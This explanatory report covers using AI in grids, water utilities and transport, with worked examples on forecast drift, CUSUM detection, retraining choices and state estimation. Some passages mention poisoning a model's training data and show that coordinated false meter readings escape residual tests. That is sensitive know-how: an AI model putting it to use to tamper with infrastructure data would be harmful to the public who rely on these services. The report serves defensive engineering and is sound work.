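# Operating AI in power, water and transport when data are incomplete, conditions change and attackers interfere

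## How AI is used to run power, water and transport

Power grids, water utilities and transport networks have run on automatic control for decades. Their operators are now adding artificial intelligence, mostly machine learning, which works out its rules from past data instead of following rules an engineer wrote. The software forecasts demand, flags equipment that behaves oddly, drafts advice for staff and, in some settings, controls machinery directly. The difficulty is keeping the service running safely when the software is wrong because conditions have changed, an instrument has failed or someone has tampered with the data.

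### One night at a water tank

A town might have a water tank that holds 2,000 cubic metres. At 10 p.m., the utility has to decide how hard to pump until 6 a.m., while electricity is cheap. If it pumps too little, the tank will be short of water at breakfast, and if it pumps too much, the tank will overflow.

The decision passes through five steps, a repeating cycle that engineers call a control loop:

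1. **Measure.** A level sensor reads 60% full.
2. **Estimate the state.** Software converts the reading into 1,200 cubic metres. One tank needs one multiplication, whereas a whole network needs a calculation from a limited set of imperfect gauges, known as state estimation.
3. **Predict.** A forecast puts use at 800 cubic metres overnight and another 1,500 between six and nine in the morning.
4. **Decide.** The utility keeps 400 cubic metres in reserve for fires, so it needs at least 1,500 of new water by six. Pumping 190 an hour for eight hours gives 1,520.
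5. **Act.** A controller sets the pump, and the next reading starts the cycle again.

If every number is right, the tank holds 1,920 cubic metres at six and 420 at nine, which is 20 above the reserve.

The sensor, the pump's controls and the computers that connect them are operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that measure and control physical processes. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer close to the pump, reads sensors and switches equipment by fixed rules. For example, it might start the pump whenever the tank holds less than 400 cubic metres. The supervisory control layer above the PLCs, usually called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), gathers readings from many sites onto operators' screens and sends the operators' instructions back to the PLCs. A demand forecast typically enters at this layer or above it, and the PLC continues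 to apply its own rules.

Those rules cannot replace the forecast. The morning peak draws 500 cubic metres an hour. If the pump can deliver only 200, a controller that starts it only when the water level is low will start it too late to stop the level from falling further.

### What the software does now

AI can do four different jobs in these systems. Forecasting estimates a future quantity, such as demand. Anomaly detection picks out readings that do not fit the usual pattern. Advice recommends an action to a person, who can refuse it. Direct control sends the software's output to the equipment without anyone approving it first. A single product can do several of these jobs, and vendors' descriptions often do not distinguish them clearly.

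In the power sector, most documented uses of AI are forecasting and anomaly detection. ERCOT, which operates the grid that carries 90% of Texas's electric load, describes two current uses in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025): forecasting the charge of batteries and the demand of large flexible customers, and detecting unusual market prices. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned power and water utility, announced in September 2026 that it was working with Google on load forecasting built around the weather model WeatherNext 2. Its finance chief, quoted in Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*, said that a one-degree error in the temperature forecast can shift demand by about 100 megawatts, and that a shortfall can cost up to $100,000 an hour in emergency power. A wrong forecast can therefore do damage even when the AI controls no equipment. Con Edison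 in New York uses AI to look for equipment problems before they affect customers, and the New York Power Authority uses it to analyse drone data on vegetation.

Language models are also used in this work, and the best-documented case is in California. The California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid, has to check each request to take a line or power plant out of service, because a wrong entry can disrupt the studies and market runs that depend on it. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, gives the system operator's account of piloting a tool to help with these requests. The tool retrieves past requests and operating procedures, flags oddities in new requests and suggests next steps, but human operators make the decisions. Smart Energy International reported the pilot in July 2025 in *California ISO pilots OATI's generative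 AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry*.

By 2026 the tool for reviewing generation and transmission requests was in production. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that more than 500 new generation requests and 200 new transmission requests arrive each day, and that staff need around 40 hours to review them. The software now works through 500-odd next-day requests in under eight minutes each night. It consists of several agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. One writes the nightly report, another answers questions with citations, and another monitors critical outages and raises alerts. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the company that built the system, and his figures measure its speed but not how often the agents miss problems. His account is based on a panel discussion. When someone asked the panellists how to test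 for missed events, they recommended comparing the output with classical methods, checking each use separately and keeping people as a second line of defence.

Other language-model tools for grid operators are at an earlier stage. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory have built GridMind, an agent that runs power-system analyses when asked in plain language. Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, presents an alarm dashboard from another US laboratory, whose AI model runs on local machines. The tool already in use at PJM, which operates the grid in much of the eastern United States, does office work. It reviews applications to connect new power plants, including proof that the developer controls the site. PJM's strategy chief, Khan (2026), says in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid."

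In the water sector, recent announcements concern products and policies more than plants running on AI. Water Online's *Xylem Vue Is Developing AI Agents To Improve Decision-Making And Data Governance* describes a vendor's platform that links a utility's operating data and know-how to AI-assisted decisions. The agents are still in development. Charlotte Water, in North Carolina, has drawn up a framework for adopting AI with its employees' involvement, and Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task* argues that its next test should be operational. Newton, in *Building The Augmented Operator*, describes utilities expanding SCADA, analytics and AI together, and wants operators trained to question what the models produce. Several Dutch water companies have used demand forecasts to control their pumping automatically for more than a decade, much as in the tank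 example.

The clearest case of direct control by AI is in transport, where Waymo's taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. The software does everything from sensing the road to steering and braking. Google's Green Light project models traffic from driving data and recommends new signal timings, but city engineers decide whether to adopt them. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) gives further examples, including ships that navigate themselves and the drones and crawling robots that inspect power lines, pipelines and water systems.

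Regulators lack figures on how common direct control by AI is outside vehicles. In September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses, noting that the extent "remains unclear", as Utility Dive reported. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, writes that early adopters in manufacturing, power grids and data centres are moving AI into the control loop, and that some are exploring agents for battery, solar and wind farms. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, and gives no count. A lack of records is one thing slowing wider use. An expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

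Nearly all the named grid deployments provide forecasts, detection or advice, so learned control of large networks is probably still uncommon. People don't make every decision, however. PLCs and protective relays have acted without human approval for decades, but they follow fixed rules that an engineer can inspect.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the official document that addresses these uses most directly. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, in collaboration with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the national cyber security agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. BP, several security companies and Australian infrastructure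 operators contributed.

The document is voluntary guidance for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. It concentrates on machine learning, large language models and AI agents, but the agencies consider it applicable to older statistical models and rule-based automation too. Their four principles are to understand AI, to consider whether it suits the particular OT use, to set up governance and testing, and to build in oversight and failsafe measures. On the business case, NSA (2025) advises integrating AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks.

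The agencies also map AI uses onto the Purdue model, a standard way of arranging industrial computers in layers from the machinery up to the office.

| Level | What sits there | AI uses in the agencies' map |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Supplying data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or holding a known safe state |
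| 2: local supervision | SCADA and operators' screens | Early signs of equipment trouble, with alerts to operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Databases of past readings, site management systems | Maintenance prediction and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office computers and company-wide analysis | Language models and agents for workflow, threat detection across office and OT data |

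Predictive models are mostly used near the equipment, in levels 0 to 3. Language models typically belong in levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the OT network. CISA and its partners say language models "almost certainly should not be used" to make safety decisions.

The map mixes established uses with potential ones, so it cannot show how often each occurs. A system's distance from the machinery also doesn't indicate how serious its effects could be. A load forecast may run on an office server and still determine how much generation a utility has ready on a freezing morning. California's outage agents mostly do planning work, but one monitors critical outages continuously, which brings a language-model system closer to live operations than the map usually places it.

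### Three ways the tank plan goes wrong

The same tank shows the three troubles that any of these systems can meet.

Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in the relation between those data and the right answer. For example, new housing might raise the morning peak to 1,800 cubic metres while the forecast stays at 1,500. Data are incomplete when measurements are missing, late or wrong, such as when the level sensor sticks at 60% although the tank is only half full. Manipulation means deliberately changing the data a system uses or learned from. An intruder might, for instance, add ten percentage points to the level signal before it reaches the PLC.

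With the pumping plan unchanged, the new housing leaves 120 cubic metres in the tank at nine instead of 420. The stuck sensor and the intruder each leave 220. All three leave the tank below its fire reserve, but the PLC's low-level rule helps only with the new housing. As the extra demand drains the tank, the true level falls to 400 and the PLC starts the pump, which is late but still useful. In the other two cases the PLC receives the same false number as the planning software, so the rule never triggers. Because the stuck sensor and the intruder cause the same shortfall, the operator who discovers it in the morning has to work out which was responsible.

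### Why infrastructure differs from office software

Operational technology (OT) controls water, electricity and vehicles, so its errors can injure people, while a bad answer from an office program usually just wastes time. The agencies' examples of systems that can hurt people include dams, wastewater treatment and traffic control. A failure in one service can also disrupt others. A power cut can stop the pumps that supply water, and a traffic signal failure can delay repair crews.

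Operators may have hours to act when managing a water tank, but grid operators adjust generation every few minutes, and the relays that isolate a damaged power line must act in a fraction of a second. CISA and its partners caution that AI systems may miss such deadlines. They say this matters most where AI takes an active part in control, where problems can escalate before operators notice. They recommend limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, but nobody can approve an action that has to happen within milliseconds. Sharma and Pursiainen would allow full automation for load balancing on that timescale, provided the design itself assures safety, and would require human approval for decisions such as restoring service after a failure. They argue for this division but do not report how any utility's system performed under it.

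Much of the equipment is old. Many sites lack standard data formats and spare computing power, which makes it harder to give a model good data or record what it did. The cases that matter most for safety are also hard to capture in a training set.

Finally, the service often cannot stop while engineers fix faulty software. If a water utility switches off its pumping software, the town still draws water from the tank, so an operator or another system must keep deciding how much to pump. A driverless taxi can stop more easily by pulling over, but a car stopped in the wrong place is a hazard.

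### Dependability and average accuracy

For these reasons, the quality to look for is dependability, which means that the system continues to deliver a safe service even when a model, a sensor or a network link has failed. Dependability is a property of the software, equipment and staff together. Average accuracy describes only the model, so a system with a more accurate model can still be less dependable.

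Suppose the utility is choosing between two forecasts of the morning peak, and plans each night to finish that peak with 100 cubic metres above the fire reserve. The first forecast is 30 cubic metres too low on 360 mornings of the year and 600 too low on five mornings in a heatwave, so its average error is about 38 cubic metres. The second is 80 too low every morning. Only the first forecast takes the town into its fire reserve, on the five heatwave mornings, even though its average error is less than half as large.

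## How conditions drift away from what a model learned

The system a model predicts keeps changing after the training data end. The town with the water tank gains a housing estate, households put solar panels on their roofs, and slime builds up on an instrument at the treatment works. These are all drift, but they are different problems, and a fix that works for one can make another worse.

### Inputs and outcomes

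Let x stand for what a model receives and y for what it has to predict. For the town, x might be the temperature, the day of the week and yesterday's water use, and y the morning peak. The training data are a sample from a joint distribution p(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination. It splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y|x)

The first factor, p(x), is how often each kind of morning occurs. A forecasting model estimates the second, p(y|x), which is how much water the town uses on that kind of morning.

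More frequent heatwaves change p(x), the distribution of inputs. The town's forecast, which failed only in heatwaves, had an average error of 38 cubic metres with five heatwave mornings a year. With 25, the average error would be 69 cubic metres, even though the model and the way people use water in hot weather had not changed. New housing changes p(y|x), the distribution of demand for given inputs, because the town now uses 300 cubic metres more on the same kind of mild Tuesday than it used to.

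Electricity prices are a real example of the second kind. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) compares day-ahead prices in 2020, a stable year, with those in the energy crisis of 2022. In 2020, prices fell as solar's share of generation rose. In 2022, high solar output no longer brought prices down consistently, so a model that had learned the 2020 pattern would often have wrongly predicted low prices on sunny days.

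When only p(x) has changed, the old records are still true, and the model mostly needs more examples of what used to be rare. When p(y|x) has changed, some of the old records mislead, and training on more of them does harm. The two also differ in how soon anyone can notice. An engineer who compares this month's inputs with the training inputs will see a change in p(x) straight away. A change in p(y|x) can leave the inputs looking ordinary until the outcomes come in. (Deciding whether to trust a model on one unfamiliar input is a separate problem.)

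### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

Drift also varies in speed. *Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting* (2025) finds abrupt, gradual and recurring changes in the electricity load of Alberta's planning areas. The pandemic and wildfires changed load abruptly, while rooftop solar has gradually reduced it, offsetting some of the growth from a rising population. Winter peaks recur, although two areas set new ones when extreme cold coincided with weak wind. Every winter is drift for a model trained on only a summer of data, but ten years of data with calendar information would cover most winter conditions.

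Gradual change has gone furthest in Australia. The market operator counts only the demand that the grid has to supply, so each new rooftop panel lowers the figure for the same sunny noon. In South Australia, grid demand fell to a record low of minus 209 megawatts on 19 October 2024, according to AEMO's *2025 South Australian Electricity Report* (2025). Mild weekend weather and outages at large industrial sites also contributed. PV Tech's *Australia's NEM sets minimum demand record as rooftop solar reaches 15GW* (2025) reports that grid demand across the national market fell to 9,666 megawatts at noon on 4 October 2025, 4% below the previous record, while rooftop solar met 61% of all consumption. Panicciari, Curtis and Grantham add in *Enhanced tools necessary for managing a high distributed solar photovoltaic electricity system* that demand now also rises and falls more steeply. A demand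 model built before the solar boom would therefore misjudge both the level of demand and how it changes over the day.

Sometimes the software causes the change. Suppose the town's forecast of 1,800 cubic metres for a hot morning triggers an automatic appeal to save water, and residents use 1,600. The database records 1,600. After retraining, the model forecasts 1,600 for the next hot morning, no appeal goes out, and the town draws 1,800. Grid records can mislead a model in the same way. *System Operations Report* (Smith and Kimmel, 2026) lists two occasions in January 2026 when the grid operator PJM called for load reductions ahead of a possible emergency. PJM's staff, not software, took those actions, but any model trained on the raw load will still treat the reduced figures as normal demand. Operators can correct for this by recording each intervention and either giving it to the model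 as an input or adding the estimated saving back to the recorded demand.

### How large the errors have been

The 2020 lockdowns are the best-measured case of sudden drift. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) studied the kind of statistical model used by their employer, the electricity company EDF. It adds up separate effects of temperature, season, type of day, and the load one day and one week earlier. They trained it on French data from 2012 to August 2019. Its average error rose from 1.39% in the period up to mid-March 2020 to 4.83% in the first month of lockdown, then fell to 3.12% from mid-April to early June. At first the model overestimated demand, because businesses had closed and weekday demand had begun to resemble Saturday demand. The researchers used measured temperatures, so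 errors in weather forecasts did not contribute to the increase.

Neural networks had the same problem. *In Search of Deep Learning Architectures for Load Forecasting* (2023) trained three networks on data from 2009 to 2018 and tested them on data from 2020. Their errors rose significantly in spring and summer. The network that lost the least accuracy during lockdown had seemed underfitted beforehand, meaning that it followed the normal pattern less closely. The study suggests this may explain its robustness.

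In January 2026 a winter storm led to errors of similar size for a partly different reason. PJM's evening-before forecast of the daily peak was off by an average of 1.87% that month. In a calmer November it had been off by 1.17%, according to RTO Insider's *load forecast error* (2026). The forecast was too high by 7.65% on 27 January and 5.41% on 28 January (Smith and Kimmel). *Winter Storm Fern* (Romero Luna, 2026), an analysis by PJM's independent market monitor, reports that forecasts for the storm put load above the winter record of 147 gigawatts, while actual load stayed under 140.

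PJM (2026) attributes the forecast error to temperatures that were higher than forecast and to the closure of schools and government offices. Even a perfect estimate of p(y|x) gives the wrong load for the wrong temperature, so the temperature error is not drift in the load model. The closures did change p(y|x) for a few days, because demand on a cold Tuesday is lower when schools are closed. PJM does not say how much each contributed. Generators also received $805 million over ten days to cover costs that market prices did not. That sum doesn't measure the cost of the forecast error, because PJM had scheduled plants early when it was unsure about fuel supplies and whether plants would start in the cold.

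Data centres have caused errors in forecasts that look further ahead. In its load forecast accuracy report, PJM (2026) compares the additional large loads it had expected at the July 2025 peak with what utilities observed. In Dominion's zone, centred on Virginia, these loads came to 5,563 megawatts, 12% above the forecast of 4,970. In American Electric Power's zone they came to 1,726 megawatts, slightly below the forecast of 1,761. An hourly model that uses yesterday's load would adjust to much of this growth as it happened, but planners have to order transformers years ahead.

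In *Short-Term and Sustained Redistribution of Residential and Non-residential Water Demand*, Sowby and Hansen built models from climate and population data for 19 water systems in Salt Lake County, Utah, and compared their predictions with actual use in 2020 and 2021. During the pandemic, demand shifted from Salt Lake City to the surrounding communities, and from businesses and institutions to homes. A forecast of the county total could stay accurate through such a shift even if the forecasts for individual systems were too high in the city and too low in the surrounding communities. The timing of demand can also change. In one mainly residential area, lockdown raised water use by 18% but made the morning peak lower and later. A utility there had to pump more water in total but needed less in storage for the morning peak.

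Instruments drift as well. Wastewater plants blow air into tanks to keep bacteria supplied with oxygen, and solids in the water coat the membranes of the oxygen probes. According to *A novel open-type biosensor for the in-situ monitoring of biochemical oxygen demand*, the signal tends to become unstable without automatic washing. *Portable Sensing Systems in Biological and Chemical Analyses* warns that small changes in a sensor's baseline can add up and mislead whoever interprets the readings. If a probe's reading drifts down by 0.05 milligrams per litre a day, it will be 1 milligram per litre too low after 20 days, though no single day's change would stand out. In the data, a dirty probe looks like a change in the water. Retraining would fit the model to the faulty readings, and its forecasts would go wrong again as soon as somebody cleaned the probe.

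Traffic forecasters must also deal with sensors being added and removed. Yin, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From XXLTraffic to EvoXXLTraffic*, assembled up to 27 years of records from nine California districts, with a separate list of sensors for each year. Many earlier benchmarks used a fixed list and covered only a few months, so they don't show these changes.

*Evaluating the Generalization Ability of Spatiotemporal Model in Urban Scenario* (2024) trained 13 models on one year of city data and tested them on that year and the next. Across six datasets, root mean square error rose by between 40% and 116%. The pandemic accounts for some of that, since several of the datasets run from 2019 into 2020. But the largest rise was in California traffic flow, where the models were trained on data from 2016, well before the pandemic. On that dataset, the average error of a leading model called STID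 rose from 14.27 to 36.76. A simplified version, without the parameters that STID learns for each sensor, had a slightly higher error in the training year, 16.07, but its error the next year was 16.23, less than half of STID's.

Yin, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoST*, found a smaller loss of accuracy over a longer period. Their forecasting models trained five years before the target year had errors 17.7% larger than those of models trained in that year. But they gave both old and new models a running correction for each sensor, so this result understates how much accuracy a frozen model would lose.

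### Detecting drift with a running sum

A utility can look for drift by checking each forecast against the outcome. Small errors are hard to interpret individually, but ten slightly low forecasts in a row probably indicate drift. The cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) detects such runs by adding up the errors.

First, take actual demand minus the forecast, and divide by the standard deviation of the errors from a period when the model worked well. Call the result e_t. The test then updates a score every hour:

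S_t = max(0, S_(t-1) + e_t - k)

The method raises an alarm when S_t passes a threshold, h. Subtracting the allowance k every hour keeps ordinary scatter from building up. Engineers usually set k to half the shift they want to catch, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. Without the maximum with zero, a long run of low demand would push S_t below zero and delay a later alarm.

Suppose the town's hourly errors have a standard deviation of 20 cubic metres, and that k = 0.5 and h = 5. From hour 5 onwards, demand runs about 20 cubic metres an hour above the forecast.

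| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e_t | 0.3 | -0.8 | 1.1 | -0.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| S_t | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

An error of 1.1 in hour 3 raises the score to 0.6, and the score returns to zero an hour later. After the shift, the score climbs to 5.1 by hour 12, triggering the alarm on the eighth reading after the shift. No single error reaches two standard deviations, so a rule that reacts only to errors above three standard deviations would miss the change.

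A lower threshold detects the shift sooner but causes more false alarms. The figures below come from a standard approximation that assumes independent, normally distributed errors.

| Threshold h | Average time between false alarms | Average delay, shift of 1 standard deviation | Average delay, shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 days | 6 hours | 17 hours |
| 5 | 39 days | 10 hours | 38 hours |
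| 8 | 2.2 years | 16 hours | 84 hours |

In the table, raising h from 5 to 8 adds six hours of delay and cuts false alarms to about one-twentieth, but those figures assume that hourly errors are independent, and real ones are not. If an afternoon is hotter than forecast, the model's predictions will be too low at two o'clock and again at three. Errors of 1.6, 1.8, 1.7, 1.5 and 1.4 on one such afternoon would take the score from zero to 5.5 and set off the alarm at h = 5, although nothing lasting had happened. Operators would do better to choose h by replaying their own past errors than to take it from a table like this one.

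The formula also detects only forecasts that are too low. Detecting forecasts that are too high, as they were in France in 2020 and at PJM in January 2026, requires a second sum that uses -e_t.

Adaptive-window methods, of which ADWIN is the best known, don't require engineers to choose the size of shift in advance. They keep a window of recent errors, try splitting it at many points, and discard the older part when the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain. If 200 older errors average zero and the latest 12 average 1.1 standard deviations, the gap is 3.7 times its standard error, which is strong evidence of a change. The method also estimates when the change began, and so which data to use for retraining. It needs more computation than CUSUM, and because it tests so many splits, it needs a stricter threshold for each one. When engineers know what size of shift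 matters to them, CUSUM usually detects it sooner.

Both methods need outcomes. In the EvoST experiments, Yin and colleagues used a one-hour traffic forecast as feedback only after the full hour had passed. The outcome of a ten-year demand forecast arrives too late to help. CISA and its partners suggest monitoring a model's outputs instead. Their example applies statistical process control, the family of methods that includes CUSUM, to a maintenance model's predictions of equipment downtime. This works without outcomes and will catch unusual predictions, but it will miss wrong predictions that look plausible. None of these alarms identifies a cause, so a line outage or a tampered meter may look the same as drift.

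### Choosing a response

The alarm also doesn't indicate whether the change will last. Suppose a storm shuts the town's schools and offices for three days, and the morning peak falls from 1,500 cubic metres to 1,180. The table gives the next morning's forecast under six responses, along with the error if the town returns to normal and the error if the fall is permanent because a large employer has closed.

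| Response after three low mornings | Next forecast | Too low by, if demand returns to 1,500 | Too high by, if demand stays at 1,180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model | 1,500 | 0 | 320 |
| Retrain on the last 30 mornings | 1,468 | 32 | 288 |
| Average the old model and one retrained on three mornings | 1,340 | 160 | 160 |
| Update daily, closing a quarter of the gap | 1,315 | 185 | 135 |
| Update daily, closing half the gap | 1,220 | 280 | 40 |
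| Retrain on the last three mornings | 1,180 | 320 | 0 |

The two errors in each row add up to 320. Tuning can only move error from one column to the other. Reducing the total requires information that the demand data do not contain, such as when the storm will clear. A forecast that is too low can drain the fire reserve, while one that is too high mostly wastes electricity unless the tank overflows, so this utility could reasonably let its forecast rise quickly and fall slowly.

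**Scheduled retraining** fits the model again on fixed dates. It takes computing time and, more importantly, staff time to test each new version, and the model isn't corrected between dates. Never retraining can be far worse. In the benchmark that Yin and colleagues used, a traffic model that was never retrained had an average error of 31.37 in one California district, against 14.16 for one retrained every year. In another district the figures were 153.33 and 21.64. These are extreme cases, because the sensor networks grew enormously over the period. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), a study of forecasts for computer capacity, followed 16 series and found that accuracy did not decline steadily in all of them. Retraining on fixed dates would have been unnecessary for some models.

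**Triggered retraining** starts only after an alarm, which saves work in quiet periods, but very little data from the new conditions exists at that point. The town's CUSUM alarm came after eight readings, too few to fit a new model. Even a week of data may be too little to train one from scratch. Yin and colleagues trained a new traffic model on about a week of recent data, and its error was 12.3% above that of a model trained in the target year. When they kept the five-year-old model and used the same week to refit only its sensor-specific parameters, the gap fell from 17.7% to 2.5%. Refitting all the parameters reduced it to 1.8%, while refitting only those shared by all sensors left it at 7.8%. In these models, the general traffic patterns still held, and it was mostly the descriptions of individual locations that were out of date. STID also has per-sensor parameters of this kind, which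 is consistent with its poor performance a year after training.

**Online updating** adjusts the model a little after every outcome. Obst and colleagues put a multiplier on each effect in their French model and used a Kalman filter to adjust the multipliers in proportion to the latest error. The adjustments are larger when the filter is set up for faster-changing conditions. In the first month of lockdown, a filter set up for unchanging conditions had an error of 4.81%, barely below the 4.83% of the model without updating. One that allowed for steady change had an error of 3.66%. The best result, 2.73%, came from a filter that was given the start date of lockdown so that it could make large adjustments from then on. Allowing such large adjustments all year would make the model overreact to ordinary variation, such as a mild weekend.

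Constant updating causes other problems. Each new version of the model goes into use before anyone has tested it. The model can learn from a fouled probe as readily as from a real change, and an attacker can manipulate it by corrupting its training data, which is known as poisoning. Updating can also hide drift, because frequent corrections keep the model's errors small and its CUSUM score low. Running a frozen copy alongside the updated model and monitoring the errors of both would show how far conditions have moved.

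**Blending** combines several forecasts and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. The French researchers blended 11 versions of their models and got an error of 3.01% in the first month, worse than the best single version. They then added a deliberately crude model that treated every day as a Saturday. Its own error was 6.09%, but it predicted too little while the others predicted too much, so adding it cut the blend's error to 2.54%. After mid-April, including it raised the error slightly, from 1.44% to 1.49%. A simple model helps when its errors run in the opposite direction to the others'. Averaging achieves little when all the models err in the same direction, and someone still has to maintain them all.

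A correction based on another country's data can also become outdated. Italy locked down a week before France, so Obst and colleagues applied the change in Italian demand to their French model. On the first two days, the adjusted model had the smallest error of the models they compared. But Italian demand recovered sooner than French demand, and from mid-April the adjusted model had an error of 6.09%, nearly twice that of the model with no correction.

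Adding a better input sometimes improves a model more than retraining it does. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) updated several lockdown load models with new observations and found almost no benefit. One model's error was 8.20% before and after. Adding data on people's movements improved accuracy by roughly 25% to 40%. If a model's only inputs are the weather and the calendar, lockdown is a change in p(y|x). With movement data as an input, much of that becomes a change in p(x), and a short record is enough to learn the effect. The French updates worked much better even though they used no such data, possibly because that model's inputs already included the previous day's load. Fine-tuning it changed little besides the weights on recent load.

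The same reasoning applies to storms. If the town's model has an input for school closures, it can learn from three storm mornings without applying those lessons to the next ordinary morning. CISA and its partners advise operators to keep updating models with new operational data, validate them in simulation before deployment, and set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems. A model that had learned to treat the storm as normal would pass a test on last week's data alone, so the test set also needs ordinary weeks. The utility should keep the old model ready to restore when the schools reopen.

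## Working with missing and faulty measurements

Updating a model helps only if its readings are correct. Operators often have fewer sensors than they need, and some of these stop sending data or give wrong readings. Software can calculate many missing values from the available readings, and the same calculation can reveal a faulty meter. How far to trust the result depends on why the readings are missing.

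### Why data are incomplete

Sensors cost money to install and maintain, so many points in a network have none. Installed sensors also stop reporting at times. *Fault-tolerant shallow recurrent decoders for sparse sensing with missing sensor measurements* (2026) charts a group of moored buoys from 2000 to 2025. The most reliable reported 97.2% of the time and the least reliable 53.0%. A broken radio link blocks readings from a working sensor, and a slow link can be as bad, because the controller can't use a reading that arrives after the decision.

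Other readings arrive on time but are wrong. Fouled oxygen probes drift out of calibration, and glare, fog or dust can hide a car from a camera. Storms can disable instruments just when operators need them.

### State estimation with three meters

In the 1960s, staff at American substations read their meters and phoned the numbers to a control centre, where engineers tried to solve the circuit equations. The readings were imprecise and came from slightly different moments, so no solution fitted them all. *Monitoring and Optimization for Power Grids* (Giannakis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2013) describes how the engineer Fred Schweppe and others proposed finding the solution that best fitted the readings instead. Grid operators still use this approach, with meters that report every few seconds.

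In its simplest form, the model is

z = Hx + e

where z is the list of readings, x is the unknown state, and e is the list of measurement errors. The matrix H gives what each meter would read for any given state. Weighted least squares picks the x that minimises

J(x) = Σ (z_i - (Hx)_i)² / σ_i²

where σ_i is the typical error of meter i. Dividing by σ_i² gives accurate meters more influence. In a real grid, power flows are not linear in the voltages, so the software solves a linear version, moves to the answer and repeats.

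Suppose three identical lines connect three substations in a triangle. The state consists of two numbers, a and b, which are the voltage angles at substations 1 and 2 relative to substation 3. Power flows from the larger angle to the smaller. With suitable units, in which 1 means 100 megawatts, the meters on the three lines should read

z12 = a - b, z13 = a, z23 = b

If a = 0.30 and b = 0.10, the readings z12, z13 and z23 are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.10. Whatever a and b are, z12 - z13 + z23 has to be zero.

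If the meter on line 1–3 now reads 0.45, the check gives 0.20 - 0.45 + 0.10 = -0.15, so something is wrong. With equal weights, least squares gives a = 0.40 and b = 0.15.

| Meter | Reading | Best fit | Residual (reading minus fit) | Correct value if only this meter is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z12 | 0.20 | 0.25 | -0.05 | 0.35 |
| z13 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| z23 | 0.10 | 0.15 | -0.05 | 0.25 |

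All three residuals are the same size because least squares has spread the error evenly. Any of the three meters could be faulty, and in each case an error of exactly 0.15 would explain the readings. The operator knows there is a fault but not where it is, and the estimate of a is 10 megawatts too high.

If the meter on line 1–2 also fails, the software can still compute a state, a = 0.45 and b = 0.10. This state fits both remaining readings exactly, so the residuals are zero, but a is now 15 megawatts too high. With two meters and two unknowns, the residuals cannot reveal any error, however large. If only z13 is left, b could have any value.

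A network is observable when its measurements are enough to determine its state, meaning that no two states would produce the same readings. The triangle is observable with any two meters but not with one. *Computing Critical k-tuples in Power Networks* (Sou, Sandberg and Johansson, 2012) defines a critical measurement as one whose loss makes the network unobservable. Residuals cannot reveal a fault in a critical measurement. When the triangle has only two meters left, both are critical, so a network can be observable even when residuals cannot reveal a fault in any of its meters.

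### Locating the faulty meter

The standard residual test divides each residual by its expected standard deviation. If the largest result exceeds a threshold, the software removes the meter that produced it and estimates the state again. It repeats these steps until no result exceeds the threshold. *Power System Anomaly Detection and Classification Utilizing WLS-EKF State Estimation* (2022) uses a threshold of 3, and the open-source estimator *JuliaGrid* (2025) applies the same procedure.

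If each meter in the triangle has a typical error of 0.02, all three normalised residuals are 4.3. The test detects the fault but cannot identify which meter to remove, because the residuals are equal. A second meter on line 1–3, correctly reading 0.30, breaks the tie.

| Meter | Reading | Best fit | Residual | Normalised residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z12 | 0.20 | 0.23 | -0.03 | 2.4 |
| z13, first meter | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 5.8 |
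| z13, second meter | 0.30 | 0.36 | -0.06 | 3.9 |
| z23 | 0.10 | 0.13 | -0.03 | 2.4 |

The faulty meter now has the largest value, and once it is removed, the other three agree exactly. The second meter is healthy, but its value also exceeds 3, so the software removes only one meter at a time. *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020) describes an alternative, estimating the error and subtracting it from the reading. Here the estimated error is 0.15, and subtracting it restores the reading to 0.30.

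Small faults go undetected. For example, if one of three meters is faulty and the other two have no error, the fault must exceed about 0.10, or 10 megawatts, to reach the threshold. Faults that are consistent with one another also go undetected, whether they have a shared cause or someone has deliberately altered several meters.

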